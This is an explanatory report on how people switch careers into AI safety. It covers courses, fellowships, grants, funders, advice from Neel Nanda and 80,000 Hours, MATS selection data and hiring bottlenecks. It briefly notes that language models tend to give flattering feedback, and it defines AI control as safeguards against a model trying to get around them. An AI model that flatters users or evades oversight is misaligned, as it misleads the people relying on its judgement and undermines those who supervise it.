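# How AI safety training programs and researchers advise people switching careers into the field

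## Which programs help people move into AI safety work?

AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm, up to catastrophe, from advanced AI systems. A system might pursue aims its makers never intended and gain too much power for anyone to correct it. A small group might use AI to take control of a country, or a lone attacker might use it to design a pathogen. These risks all fall under the top entries in the list of world problems on *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, the home page of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice.

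BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs introductory courses, estimates that "a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. Several non-profits now look for newcomers, teach them and sometimes pay them while they learn. Someone switching from another field is likely to deal with at least one of these organizations.

### Three kinds of role

Technical research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems safe and to test whether they are. Ethan Perez, a former advisee quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI*, leads the AI control team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI control is the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them.

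Governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that steer AI. Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has a jobs page called the *Opportunities Board*. A typical advertisement there was for a Manager of AI Safety and Security Policy in Washington, paying $75,000 to $90,000 a year.

Generalist roles cover operations, program management, research management, leadership and field-building (bringing people, money and organisations into AI safety). The *Opportunities Board* has also listed one of these roles, a program lead in San Francisco to run BlueDot's grants for people changing careers.

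People can switch between policy and technical work. MATS, a research fellowship, tells applicants that its past fellows include senior policymakers who moved into technical work on AI security.

### Introductory courses and advice calls

The usual route is an introductory course, a call with a career adviser, a project or a bootcamp (short, intensive technical training), a fellowship, and then a job. A fellowship here is a selective program, usually paid and a few months long, in which a newcomer does a project under a mentor.

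Many people skip steps, and the rules mostly allow this. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* are open to people who have never taken a BlueDot course, and applicants to MATS's *Autumn 2026* round needed no previous AI safety experience. Alexandra Souly was working on cloud automation as a software engineer at Microsoft when she took BlueDot's first course. A grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving then let her quit her job and paid for a master's degree on the way to AI safety research.

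BlueDot Impact's courses are a first step into the field. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, taught its first AI safety course to 400 participants in 2022, and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. As of November 2026, its courses are free and online, and each takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most people begin with the AGI Strategy course. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what humans can. They then specialise in technical AI safety, governance, or biosecurity (defence against biological threats that AI makes easier to create). People new to the subject can take a free 90-minute course before any of these.

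BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course takes 25 hours, divided into five blocks. In each block, participants read and write for three hours, then spend two hours on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator from the field. The readings cover where AI development is heading, what good and bad outcomes would look like, and proposals for reaching the good ones and avoiding the bad. BlueDot designed the course for experienced people in policy, security, operations or engineering who want to redirect their skills, for people already moving towards a technical or governance job, and for serious newcomers. Participants should finish with a view on which problems matter and which path suits them, but 25 hours is too short to train them as researchers.

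Some later courses call for more background knowledge. In a July 2026 course list, BlueDot Impact asked people entering its Technical AI Safety course to understand the basics of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from data.

BlueDot Impact's home page lists more than 10,000 alumni, and its page for AGI Strategy puts the number of people trained at 12,000. Both numbers are larger than BlueDot's own estimate of how many people work in the field, so many alumni must be doing something else.

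BlueDot also offers Rapid Grants, which pay up to $20,000 for a project, an event or the test of an idea. By November 2026 it had made 1,359 of them, averaging a little over $3,000. Its larger grants, from $20,000 to $200,000, go to journalists and other creators, founders of new projects, and people leaving a job to enter the field, who receive Career Transition Grants.

80,000 Hours offers career advice calls, and its advisers have spoken with more than 8,000 people. The application takes about ten minutes, and applicants hear back in two to three weeks. Software does part of the initial screening, and its decision can stand without human review when 80,000 Hours is highly confident that it matches what staff would decide. The service currently favours people who could make a big difference soon, which often means those with at least five years of work experience, though students may also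 apply. On the call, an adviser can explain which roles are hard to fill, test the caller's reasoning about a decision, or offer an introduction. Last year, advisers made over 1,500 introductions to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators. People who don't get a call can use an AI advisor on the site.

80,000 Hours also publishes a career guide, a podcast and career reviews, which assess particular lines of work. Its services mostly cover jobs in the United States and Britain. MATS points applicants to several other free career advice services, including Successif and SteadFast, which both work with experienced professionals.

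### Projects, bootcamps and fellowships

After a course, most switchers need some work to show before a fellowship. MATS suggests that technical people try the bootcamps ARENA and ML4Good, the research program SPAR, or their own project. BlueDot also offers a 30-hour Project Sprint, in which participants make a small technical contribution to safety research with weekly mentoring. The sprint requires coding experience.

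MATS is a much larger commitment than BlueDot's first course. Its name once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, "alignment" being the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week for ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, so a twelve-week fellow works about 480 hours, compared with 25 for the BlueDot course. MATS has more than 100 mentors, who come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from non-profits such as Redwood Research. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps when a project gets stuck.

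MATS applicants choose among seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. Within a track they apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Streams differ in how fellows choose projects and what background they need. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows try them out for about a week before stating their preferences. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, wants fellows with a strong maths background. One biosecurity stream in the Autumn 2026 round focused on stockpiling protective equipment against engineered pathogens, and a background in physical science was helpful but optional.

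In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, a cohort being the group of people who take one round together. The MATS announcement of the first autumn cohort also introduced the biosecurity and founding tracks. The terms have changed from round to round, so older descriptions of the program mislead:

- For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks and $12,000 for compute, the computing power that experiments run on.
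- The autumn 2026 round lasted ten weeks, with $5,000 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month.
- For winter 2027, which runs from January 19 to April 10, MATS is paying $6,400 a month. The compute budget goes up to $8,000 a month in non-technical streams and $16,000 in technical ones.
- The next round open to applicants is summer 2027, from June 1 to August 20. MATS will take applications from December 17, 2026 and lists a stipend of $19,200, which is the winter rate over three months.

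Housing, meals and travel come on top. The monthly stipend has thus risen by more than a quarter in a year.

Many MATS fellows stay longer than the initial twelve weeks. They can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, now at $7,680 a month, and MATS accepts more than 80% of those who apply. When it advertised the summer 2026 round, about three quarters of fellows were continuing this way. For them, the fellowship lasts nine to fifteen months, which is closer to a fixed-term research job than to a course. The program has also been growing. MATS reported 446 fellows in its summer 2026 announcement and 631 alumni in its winter 2027 announcement. A separate MATS Residency takes up to 30 people a year.

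Some fellowships do not focus on research. The Deep Field Fellowship, one of BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, brings people to San Francisco full-time for eight weeks and covers flights, housing and food. The next one runs from February 1 to March 26, 2027. The fellowship is meant to give participants "context", the field's word for knowing its problems, organisations and arguments well enough to discuss them. BlueDot intends it for people who have already decided to work on AI safety but are new to the field or know only one part of it.

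Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, was leading Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2025. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the inside of an AI model to work out how and why it does what it does. Nanda publishes career advice for newcomers, including a plan for learning the subject, and had mentored about 50 people by then, mainly through MATS. He has no doctorate and was running the team at 26. He attributes this mostly to luck, because he entered a tiny field just before it grew and the team's previous lead stepped down a few months after he arrived. Newcomers can use his advice on how to do research, but they can't count on similar timing.

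The 80,000 Hours job board is the main tool among these programs for the last step, finding a job. Its staff list advertised vacancies that they think could help with a major problem or build the skills to do so later. They normally spend less than a minute on a role if they already know the organisation and the type of work. A listing is an endorsement of the role, not the employer. 80,000 Hours also tells readers not to draw conclusions from a role's absence, which is sensible because the board has thin coverage of new organisations and of countries outside the US and UK.

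### Who pays

Philanthropists fund these programs, so the courses and calls are free and the fellowships pay. By far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an August 2026 digest based partly on best guesses, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, followed by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, at $60 million. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient supplied roughly three quarters of the money from the funders listed.

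Coefficient funds each of the programs above. It has given 80,000 Hours over £20 million of the roughly £45 million the organisation had received by January 2026, according to its *Our donors* page. In June 2024 Coefficient recommended about $3.4 million for two rounds of MATS (Open Philanthropy, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). It also funds BlueDot and pays some switchers directly, as it did with Souly. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the danger lies in how large a single funder is and how much grantees rely on it, rather than in the number of funders. If Coefficient changed its mind, a switcher's adviser, fellowship and eventual employer could all be affected at once.

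Dependence on Coefficient may be easing. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that in 2026 Coefficient will give $1 billion, with another $350 million coming through Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. If those guesses are right, Coefficient's share of the listed money will fall to a little over half.

These advisers also recruit for the field, so they have a stake in people entering it. BlueDot's stated mission is to "build the workforce that protects humanity". 80,000 Hours' *Open position* notice for a new adviser includes headhunting (finding candidates for particular jobs) among its career services. MATS exists to relieve what it considers a shortage of talent, and fellows in its Anthropic stream often go on to jobs at Anthropic, so a mentor there may be picking a future colleague. 80,000 Hours accepts no corporate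 sponsorship, and MATS says it has no financial interest in the AI industry, but all three organizations believe the field needs more people and raise money on that belief. Career switchers have reason to allow for this when these organizations describe how badly the field needs newcomers. 80,000 Hours does promise that its advisers will tell callers when they could do more good by staying where they are.

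## What do the programs and researchers tell a career switcher to do?

Neel Nanda and 80,000 Hours both tell newcomers to stop studying and start doing things sooner than feels comfortable. Nanda writes for aspiring mechanistic interpretability researchers, while 80,000 Hours advises people seeking any kind of role.

### Nanda's plan for learning research

Nanda's plan, last updated in September 2025, has three stages and assumes basic Python and some introductory machine learning.

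The first stage lasts at most a month, which he counts as about 200 working hours, so someone studying in the evenings would need longer. The newcomer gets fluent in linear algebra, writes a small transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) from scratch, and learns a few standard techniques for looking inside a model. In one exercise, the learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, and records the numbers the network computes internally. The learner then subtracts the sad average from the happy average. Adding the difference to those internal numbers while the model writes should make its text happier.

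Nanda sets a time limit because he sees academics spend months reading papers before they write any code. People who have started a project find out which gaps in their knowledge matter and can go back to fill them.

In the second stage, the newcomer spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nanda bases this on how quickly each skill gets feedback. A researcher learns within minutes or hours whether an experiment works, but needs weeks to learn when to abandon a project and months to learn whether an idea was any good. He therefore tells beginners not to worry yet about research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them. They can borrow an idea instead, for example by extending a published paper. If two hours of work have taught them nothing, he advises trying another approach. He also tells them to assume that each result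 is false until they have tried hard to disprove it, especially if it is exciting.

In the third stage, newcomers do full projects in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, they continue the project only if it is going very well. Nanda wants people at this stage to write up and publish what they find. He calls public research the best credential for jobs, doctorates and finding mentors. Hiring managers know little about applicants, who all want to look like a perfect fit, so managers rely on evidence that is hard to fake.

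The first two stages take at most two months for someone working full-time. They prepare people for independent research and often for an academic lab, but most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers, and he has little advice on fixing it beyond working in large codebases. Experienced software engineers may have an advantage over people from academia.

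Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone entering a field without using language models is making a mistake. He thinks most people use them too passively, by asking for a summary of a paper. He would rather they summarise the paper themselves and have the model correct them, or ask it for exercises. Models' feedback tends to be flattering, so he suggests pretending that someone else wrote the text and asking for brutal criticism. He tells people learning to code to write the code themselves and use the model only as a tutor. He expected his advice on particular tools to go out of date quickly, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones he recommended.

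Nanda also thinks a good mentor greatly speeds up learning, and when he began supervising, he was surprised by how much a weekly check-in helped. He suggests emailing the first author of a paper or someone who has recently joined a team, rather than the most famous person in the area, whom newcomers often email but who is the least likely to have time. The email should start with the most impressive things about the sender and ask for something small, ideally a question the recipient can answer within a minute. A chat about a paper can turn into mentoring later. Nanda tells people who ask him for mentorship to apply to MATS.

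### The 80,000 Hours sequence

An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people about AI careers published a more general sequence in 2026. It begins with learning the context, which the adviser thinks takes a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, or about seven weeks at half an hour a day. Newcomers should then be able to talk for half an hour with someone in the field and come across as understanding the main problems and a few possible solutions. They also need a view, though not necessarily a confident one, on how fast AI will progress, which problems are most pressing, and which organisations have sensible plans. Employers want this even for jobs outside research, and they reject some otherwise promising candidates who don't seem to understand what the organisation is trying to do.

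The next step is to test fit through several small projects, each taking a weekend or a few evenings. Someone might write a blog post about a think tank report, build a data dashboard or host an event. If they find the work miserable, they learn that before quitting a job for it.

The adviser then encourages people to apply even if they aren't sure they are competitive, because many applicants underrate themselves and can learn from interviews and work tests even when they fail. The adviser suggests sending about 25% of applications to dream jobs and 50% to the roles that are the person's main focus. Depending on circumstances, the rest can go to safer jobs outside AI safety where the person would spend a year building a particular skill.

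Meanwhile, the adviser recommends talking to people in the field, and thinks a half-hour coffee with one of them can teach more than a month of private study. The adviser also recommends visiting or moving to San Francisco, London or Washington. A referral saves an employer time, but many AI safety organisations hire people who applied without one, and many use paid work tests that they grade anonymously.

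The adviser suggests larger side projects only after this, for people who aren't getting jobs or fellowships. Nanda has people start projects in the second month. They probably differ because they have different jobs in mind, since an experienced operations manager already has a record to show, unlike a new researcher.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* summarises answers from 38 people running AI safety organisations. When asked how newcomers should build skills, they mentioned BlueDot courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Several said that, outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship can provide enough context for someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. One to three years of general policy experience is also enough for a policy role. The leaders had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience,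 Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. The short newsletter doesn't include the number of people who gave each answer.

MATS gives its applicants similar advice but puts more weight on research. Its strongest candidates show commitment to the mission, a track record relevant to their chosen stream, and credible references. MATS suggests publishing blog posts and findings, and practising coding challenges for streams that have a coding test.

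### Does publishing work get people hired?

The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly favoured working in public, through blog posts, videos or software that others can use. They said this shows that applicants can do the work and are energetic and reasonable. 80,000 Hours itself recently hired a man who had built a career platform for AI safety. Someone in its network had recommended him, but he still had to pass a multi-stage assessment.

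Publishing may matter less than knowing the right people. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technical organisations have too few senior people to train juniors, so they rely mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's endorsement. The 80,000 Hours adviser also warns that side projects are "not a silver bullet" for people without relevant job experience. Nanda values both publishing and connections. He thinks references are mostly useless unless the hiring manager knows the referee, and that this is one reason to do a program like MATS, where the mentor often knows people who are hiring. For a newcomer without connections, a published project may be most useful for getting a first mentor or collaborator.

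### How long does a switch take?

The 80,000 Hours adviser thinks that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months. A research engineer's guide to entering the field puts it at about a year. The difference may partly reflect people's starting points, since the adviser also says that those without relevant experience may first need a job elsewhere for a year.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes some people who switched careers in a few months and others who took much longer. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology startup, received a grant for three to six months. He dropped his study plan for an internship at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which then hired him full-time. Cecil Abungu, who worked on constitutional law, spent a year at two research groups while moving into AI governance. Coefficient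 chose these cases to advertise its grants, so the typical switch may well be slower. Three months seems a reasonable hope for someone whose skills already fit a role, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much to save.

### Is another degree worth it?

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* generally don't cover a master's or a PhD, because BlueDot thinks that for most people a degree isn't the most direct route into the work. Coefficient Giving does pay for graduate study, including Alexandra Souly's master's in machine learning and part of Abungu's PhD at Cambridge. After her master's, Souly interned in Berkeley and then joined the British government's AI Security Institute. MATS lists a master's or PhD with a strong supervisor as one way to improve an application.

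Nanda, who has no PhD, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that people wrongly assume they must finish one. He sees a PhD as a place to learn, so he thinks a student who gets a good research job has achieved its purpose and should leave. He persuaded Josh Engels to leave his interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team. He advises students to seriously consider their other options at least every six months. He also thinks a supervisor's quality matters more than the choice between university and industry, and that the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they have no time.

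The case for a PhD is strongest for people who want to lead research. Nanda accepts that universities give students more freedom to set their own agenda than most companies do. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that an experienced mentor can quickly spot a dead end that would take a newcomer six months to discover. Over a ten-year horizon, a graduate would still have about five years to contribute as a research lead. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* counters that three to seven years is a long time if advanced AI may arrive soon, and that people in the field care about good work rather than degrees. For a mid-career switcher who wants to contribute to existing projects, the case for a PhD looks weak. A one-year master's takes much less time and can make sense for someone who lacks the technical basics, as it did for Souly.

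### Grants for leaving a job

BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million across 84 Career Transition Grants, an average of about $63,000, well below the $200,000 maximum. Recipients work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity and can't hold even a part-time job during the grant. They send weekly updates and check in regularly with BlueDot to decide whether to continue or change the plan.

Applicants for a BlueDot grant need evidence that they have already started moving into AI safety, such as recent research, writing, policy work or organising. Strong work from another field can count too. They need a serious guess about how they could contribute and a way to test it, but not a fixed career plan. The application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot usually decides in about two weeks. Anyone who finds a full-time job during the grant returns the unspent money. BlueDot can't send money to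 some countries, including India and China.

Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country and has funded part-time study. It aims to respond within six weeks. Its test of need is stricter than BlueDot's. It looks for people who can't find enough money elsewhere or whose other funding comes with serious restrictions, while BlueDot requires only that the grant meaningfully improve the transition, for example by letting someone start sooner.

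BlueDot wants recent evidence, so the safest order is to do a small project while still employed, apply for the grant, and resign once the money is agreed. The grant is not a salary, and recipients have to work out the tax themselves.

### What predicted selection at MATS?

A May 2026 analysis of MATS applications can be used to check some of this advice. The analysis is unsigned and isn't hosted on MATS's own website, so its origin is uncertain. It reports about 120 offers from some 2,200 applications, a rate of 5.5%, which is within the 4–7% range MATS publishes for applicants. This match makes the analysis more credible but doesn't confirm its detailed results. Its summaries sometimes contradict its tables, which are more reliable.

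A language model screened the applications for summer 2026 and then scored those that passed. On the Empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The formula cut the research score by 40% for people whose experience was far from the streams they chose, which put many career switchers at a disadvantage. Mentors then ranked the 189 finalists they wanted, or 8.6% of all applicants.

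The analysis uses AUC to measure how well a score predicts whether a mentor ranked an applicant. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom no mentor ranked, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that having more kinds of prior involvement in AI safety, such as a course or a research program, barely predicted an applicant's ranking. The number of kinds applicants ticked on the form had an AUC of 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. The count treats a weekend's reading and a year's research as equal if each is one tick, and it doesn't measure what people learned, so this result doesn't mean that courses are useless. Length of involvement predicted ranking somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.597 among the applicants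 who gave a usable answer.

Applicants also put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely their order matched a reference order. This score had an AUC of 0.646. Mentors ranked 3.8% of the applicants who scored in the lowest fifth and 15.1% of those who scored in the highest. This somewhat supports the advice to build context before applying. But the score partly reflects agreement with MATS as well as understanding, so a thoughtful applicant with unusual views could do badly.

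References showed a larger gap. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. They ranked only 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI, compared with 9.2% of those without one. Many career switchers would name a former boss from such an industry. The referee may not be the cause, since people who know someone at an AI safety organisation have often worked in the field already. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covered an earlier cohort and found that fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation later got slightly higher ratings from their mentors, 7.65 against 7.31 out of 10. Once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores, knowing about the referee did not help predict those ratings. A switcher could still benefit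 from doing a small project with someone in the field before applying.

The advice to apply early also holds up fairly well. In *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of first-timers. Some of the gap must come from weaker applicants not reapplying after a rejection, but a failed attempt clearly doesn't rule anyone out.

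*Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that mentors ranked 5.5% of finalists who applied to only one or two streams, compared with 18.7% of those who applied to three to five. The two groups had similar average scores on the Empirical track's formula. The summary says most of the benefit of applying widely comes from stronger applicants doing so, but its own model gives the number of streams more weight than the score.

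In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, scores on a standard coding test predicted admission to three earlier cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78. Among the 57 to 71 fellows per cohort with both a test score and a mentor's rating, the two had almost no relation or a slightly negative one (correlations of -0.18 to 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Most people with low scores weren't admitted, so the data can't show how they would have done. Applicants to a stream with a coding test should still practise for it, because a bad score may keep them out.

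The advice to publish has the best support. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* finds that reviewers' scores for publication record were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. This supports Nanda's emphasis on finished research more than it supports blogging in general. But *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that everything in the application together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort, so a rejection from MATS is weak evidence that someone would make a poor researcher.

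## Are there more people trying to enter than funded jobs?

More people are probably trying to enter than there are funded jobs, at least among junior researchers. Nobody has a reliable count of funded vacancies, so most of the evidence is about how many people apply and how few get in. The closest thing to a count is a list that one field-builder compiled in summer 2026 to place experienced operations staff. It had about 300 roles, of which some 200 were still live and 110 were open to the public, but it may well omit many research jobs.

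*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that roughly 1,100 to a few thousand people work in AI safety. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. If they all wanted a first job in AI safety, the field might have to grow by half or more that year to employ them. The number of job seekers is lower because one person may take several fellowships and some fellows go on to a PhD.

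### How hard is it to get in?

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The rate rose to 5.7% for summer 2026, with 126 offers from 2,203 applications, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS applications. Of those applicants, 804 reached the final stage and 519 were invited to a work test or interview. MATS waitlisted the 63 applicants whom mentors ranked but who didn't get an offer.

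Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, typically accepts around 3% of applicants. More than one leader in the 80,000 Hours survey recommended it to newcomers. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and its staff guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programs have stayed roughly constant for two years because the number of places has grown along with interest.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* estimates that each fellowship round ends in hundreds and sometimes thousands of rejections. Jobs also draw many applicants: a commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* mentions 300 to 500 per position, and *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), a set of interviews with career switchers and employers, reports 670 for one special projects role.

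These numbers overstate the competition, since the same people apply to many places and AI makes it easy to send a weak application. But one hiring manager in those interviews routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance. Even if the other applicants had no chance, most of those 20 would still not be hired.

### Is a fellowship application worth the time?

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator for this decision. It works out roughly as follows:

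Value of applying = P × (F + I − C) + £10 − (hours × value of an hour)

P is the chance of getting in. F is the stipend plus covered costs, and I is what the applicant thinks the mentoring, contacts and positive impact are worth. C is what they would earn otherwise, and the £10 is a token sum for what they learn by applying.

One of Pivotal's examples is an early-career professional with a 10% chance of getting in, who values an hour at £60 and would give up £16,000 in pay. The fellowship provides £7,500, and the applicant values the intangible benefits at £10,000. Getting in is therefore worth £1,500 more than staying put, so a 10% chance is worth £150. Applying is worthwhile if it takes two hours, which cost £120, but not if it takes three, which cost £180.

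Those hours cover only the forms. Shortlisted candidates also do a short video interview, a work task and a personal interview. Suppose the forms take two hours and the later stages six. At MATS, about a quarter of the people invited to a work test or interview got an offer. If Pivotal is similar, someone with a 10% chance of an offer has about a 40% chance of reaching the later stages. The expected time is then 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.4 hours, which costs £264, so applying loses £104 on average.

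The answer depends far more on the other guesses than on the hours. If the applicant values the intangible benefits at £11,100 instead of £10,000, the loss becomes a small gain. If they have already left their job and expect no other income, C is zero and the same application is worth about £1,500.

A reader objected that many applicants are already sending as many applications as they have energy for, so each application with a low chance of success replaces a more promising one elsewhere. The reader also suspected that a few applicants have a very good chance while most have almost none. Pivotal replied that what applicants would otherwise do during the fellowship matters much more than the few hours they spend applying. That is true for someone choosing between Pivotal and their current job, but someone applying to ten programs should compare them with each other, and the calculator covers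 only one program at a time.

### Why don't employers with money hire more people?

More funding doesn't automatically create junior jobs, because junior staff need supervision. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. He concluded that the main bottleneck for technical organisations is a shortage of senior people who can mentor. Each mentor can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore hire people who need little supervision and put great weight on trusted references.

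This makes it hard for newcomers to get the experience that employers want. Fellowships help by letting a mentor watch someone work for a few months. But some employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter, and Teichman's report gives impressions from interviews rather than counts.

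More than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications also told BlueDot that they struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They didn't require years of AI safety experience from people with a strong record elsewhere. Most of their organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of big technology companies, so they look for people with reasons other than money to join.

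Some larger organisations had enough senior people to take on more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them. AI companies mostly draw the engineers who build safety measures into products from their existing workforce, so outsiders have a better chance at research roles. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, too few to fund every promising project.

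### Will AI do the junior work?

The employers Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They had found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. Senior engineers notice when generated code is badly designed, but juniors often accept it, and someone else has to rewrite it later.

Figures from November 2026 suggest this may happen sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents were much better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for inference (running a finished model).

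Many of the tasks that a supervisor gives a new researcher take a few hours, so these figures are a bad sign for junior jobs. But they come from one company's own work, and an AI safety non-profit with less computing power and less polished tools may not get the same results. For now, a career switcher who can build and fix complex software looks safer than one who mainly runs routine experiments. Employers still mostly want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expect people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

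### Why do experienced people struggle too?

Many professionals from other fields struggle to enter AI safety, which is surprising if employers want people who need little supervision. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people from organisations or talent programs. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

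One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer wasn't familiar with their earlier submission. Candidates often weren't told why they had failed, so they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had only described it badly. Seven eventually felt they couldn't keep investing in the switch, and five put their energy into their own projects.

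*New talent is coming to AI safety* argues that employers and outsiders look for different signs of competence. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that test familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate has attended or whether they know the vocabulary. Candidates don't gain this familiarity from experience in other fields. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government staff are too rigid for AI safety, although public health workers constantly make decisions with too little information.

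Employers have some reason to be careful. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Other hiring managers have had bad experiences with senior recruits who didn't share the organisation's aims. The interviews probably overstate the problem, because most of the switchers came forward after reading an earlier article about it, and the article reporting the interviews doesn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying.

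Even so, the caution has a downside when jobs stay empty. The field-builder with the list of 300 roles found that only 7 of 27 searches for senior operations staff had filled the post in the previous six months. They had also met many experienced people who had taken several BlueDot courses and thought seriously about the risks. Some were rejected at the first stage of hiring and others at the last, often over "cultural fit". One possible reason is that young founders advertise for a senior person before they are ready to give one real authority.

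*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests a separate route for mid-career people, who can rarely leave a good job for a three-month fellowship with nothing certain afterwards. Organisers would pick people by their track record and invite them to a weekend workshop. Those who wanted to switch could then get a grant, such as BlueDot's, and an introduction to a co-founder or advisers. An event called Praxis has already tried the workshop step with champion debaters.

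A commenter doubted that a week of reading and a weekend could teach newcomers to think as people in the field do. The commenter argued that some obstacles usefully filter for commitment, but conceded that family responsibilities can stop committed people too. The obstacles seem a poor test of commitment because they also stop people who lack savings. An employer would learn more from a paid trial about whether someone can do the work.

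### Do the programs get people into jobs?

Several programs report high placement rates. MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. LASR Labs, another research program, reports 90%, and the Talos Fellowship reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni). BlueDot reports a lower figure, with 25% of its graduates landing "impactful roles" within six months.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked what 17 of the field's training programs had published about their results. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had published a comparison group. BlueDot didn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only program that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Before relying on a program's placement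 rate, a career switcher could ask what it counts as a placement, how many graduates it contacted and how many replied.

Even an accurate placement rate wouldn't show what difference the program made. MATS picks driven people with relevant skills, and many of them might have found jobs without it. In its alumni survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters adds that a placement only makes the field bigger if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good.

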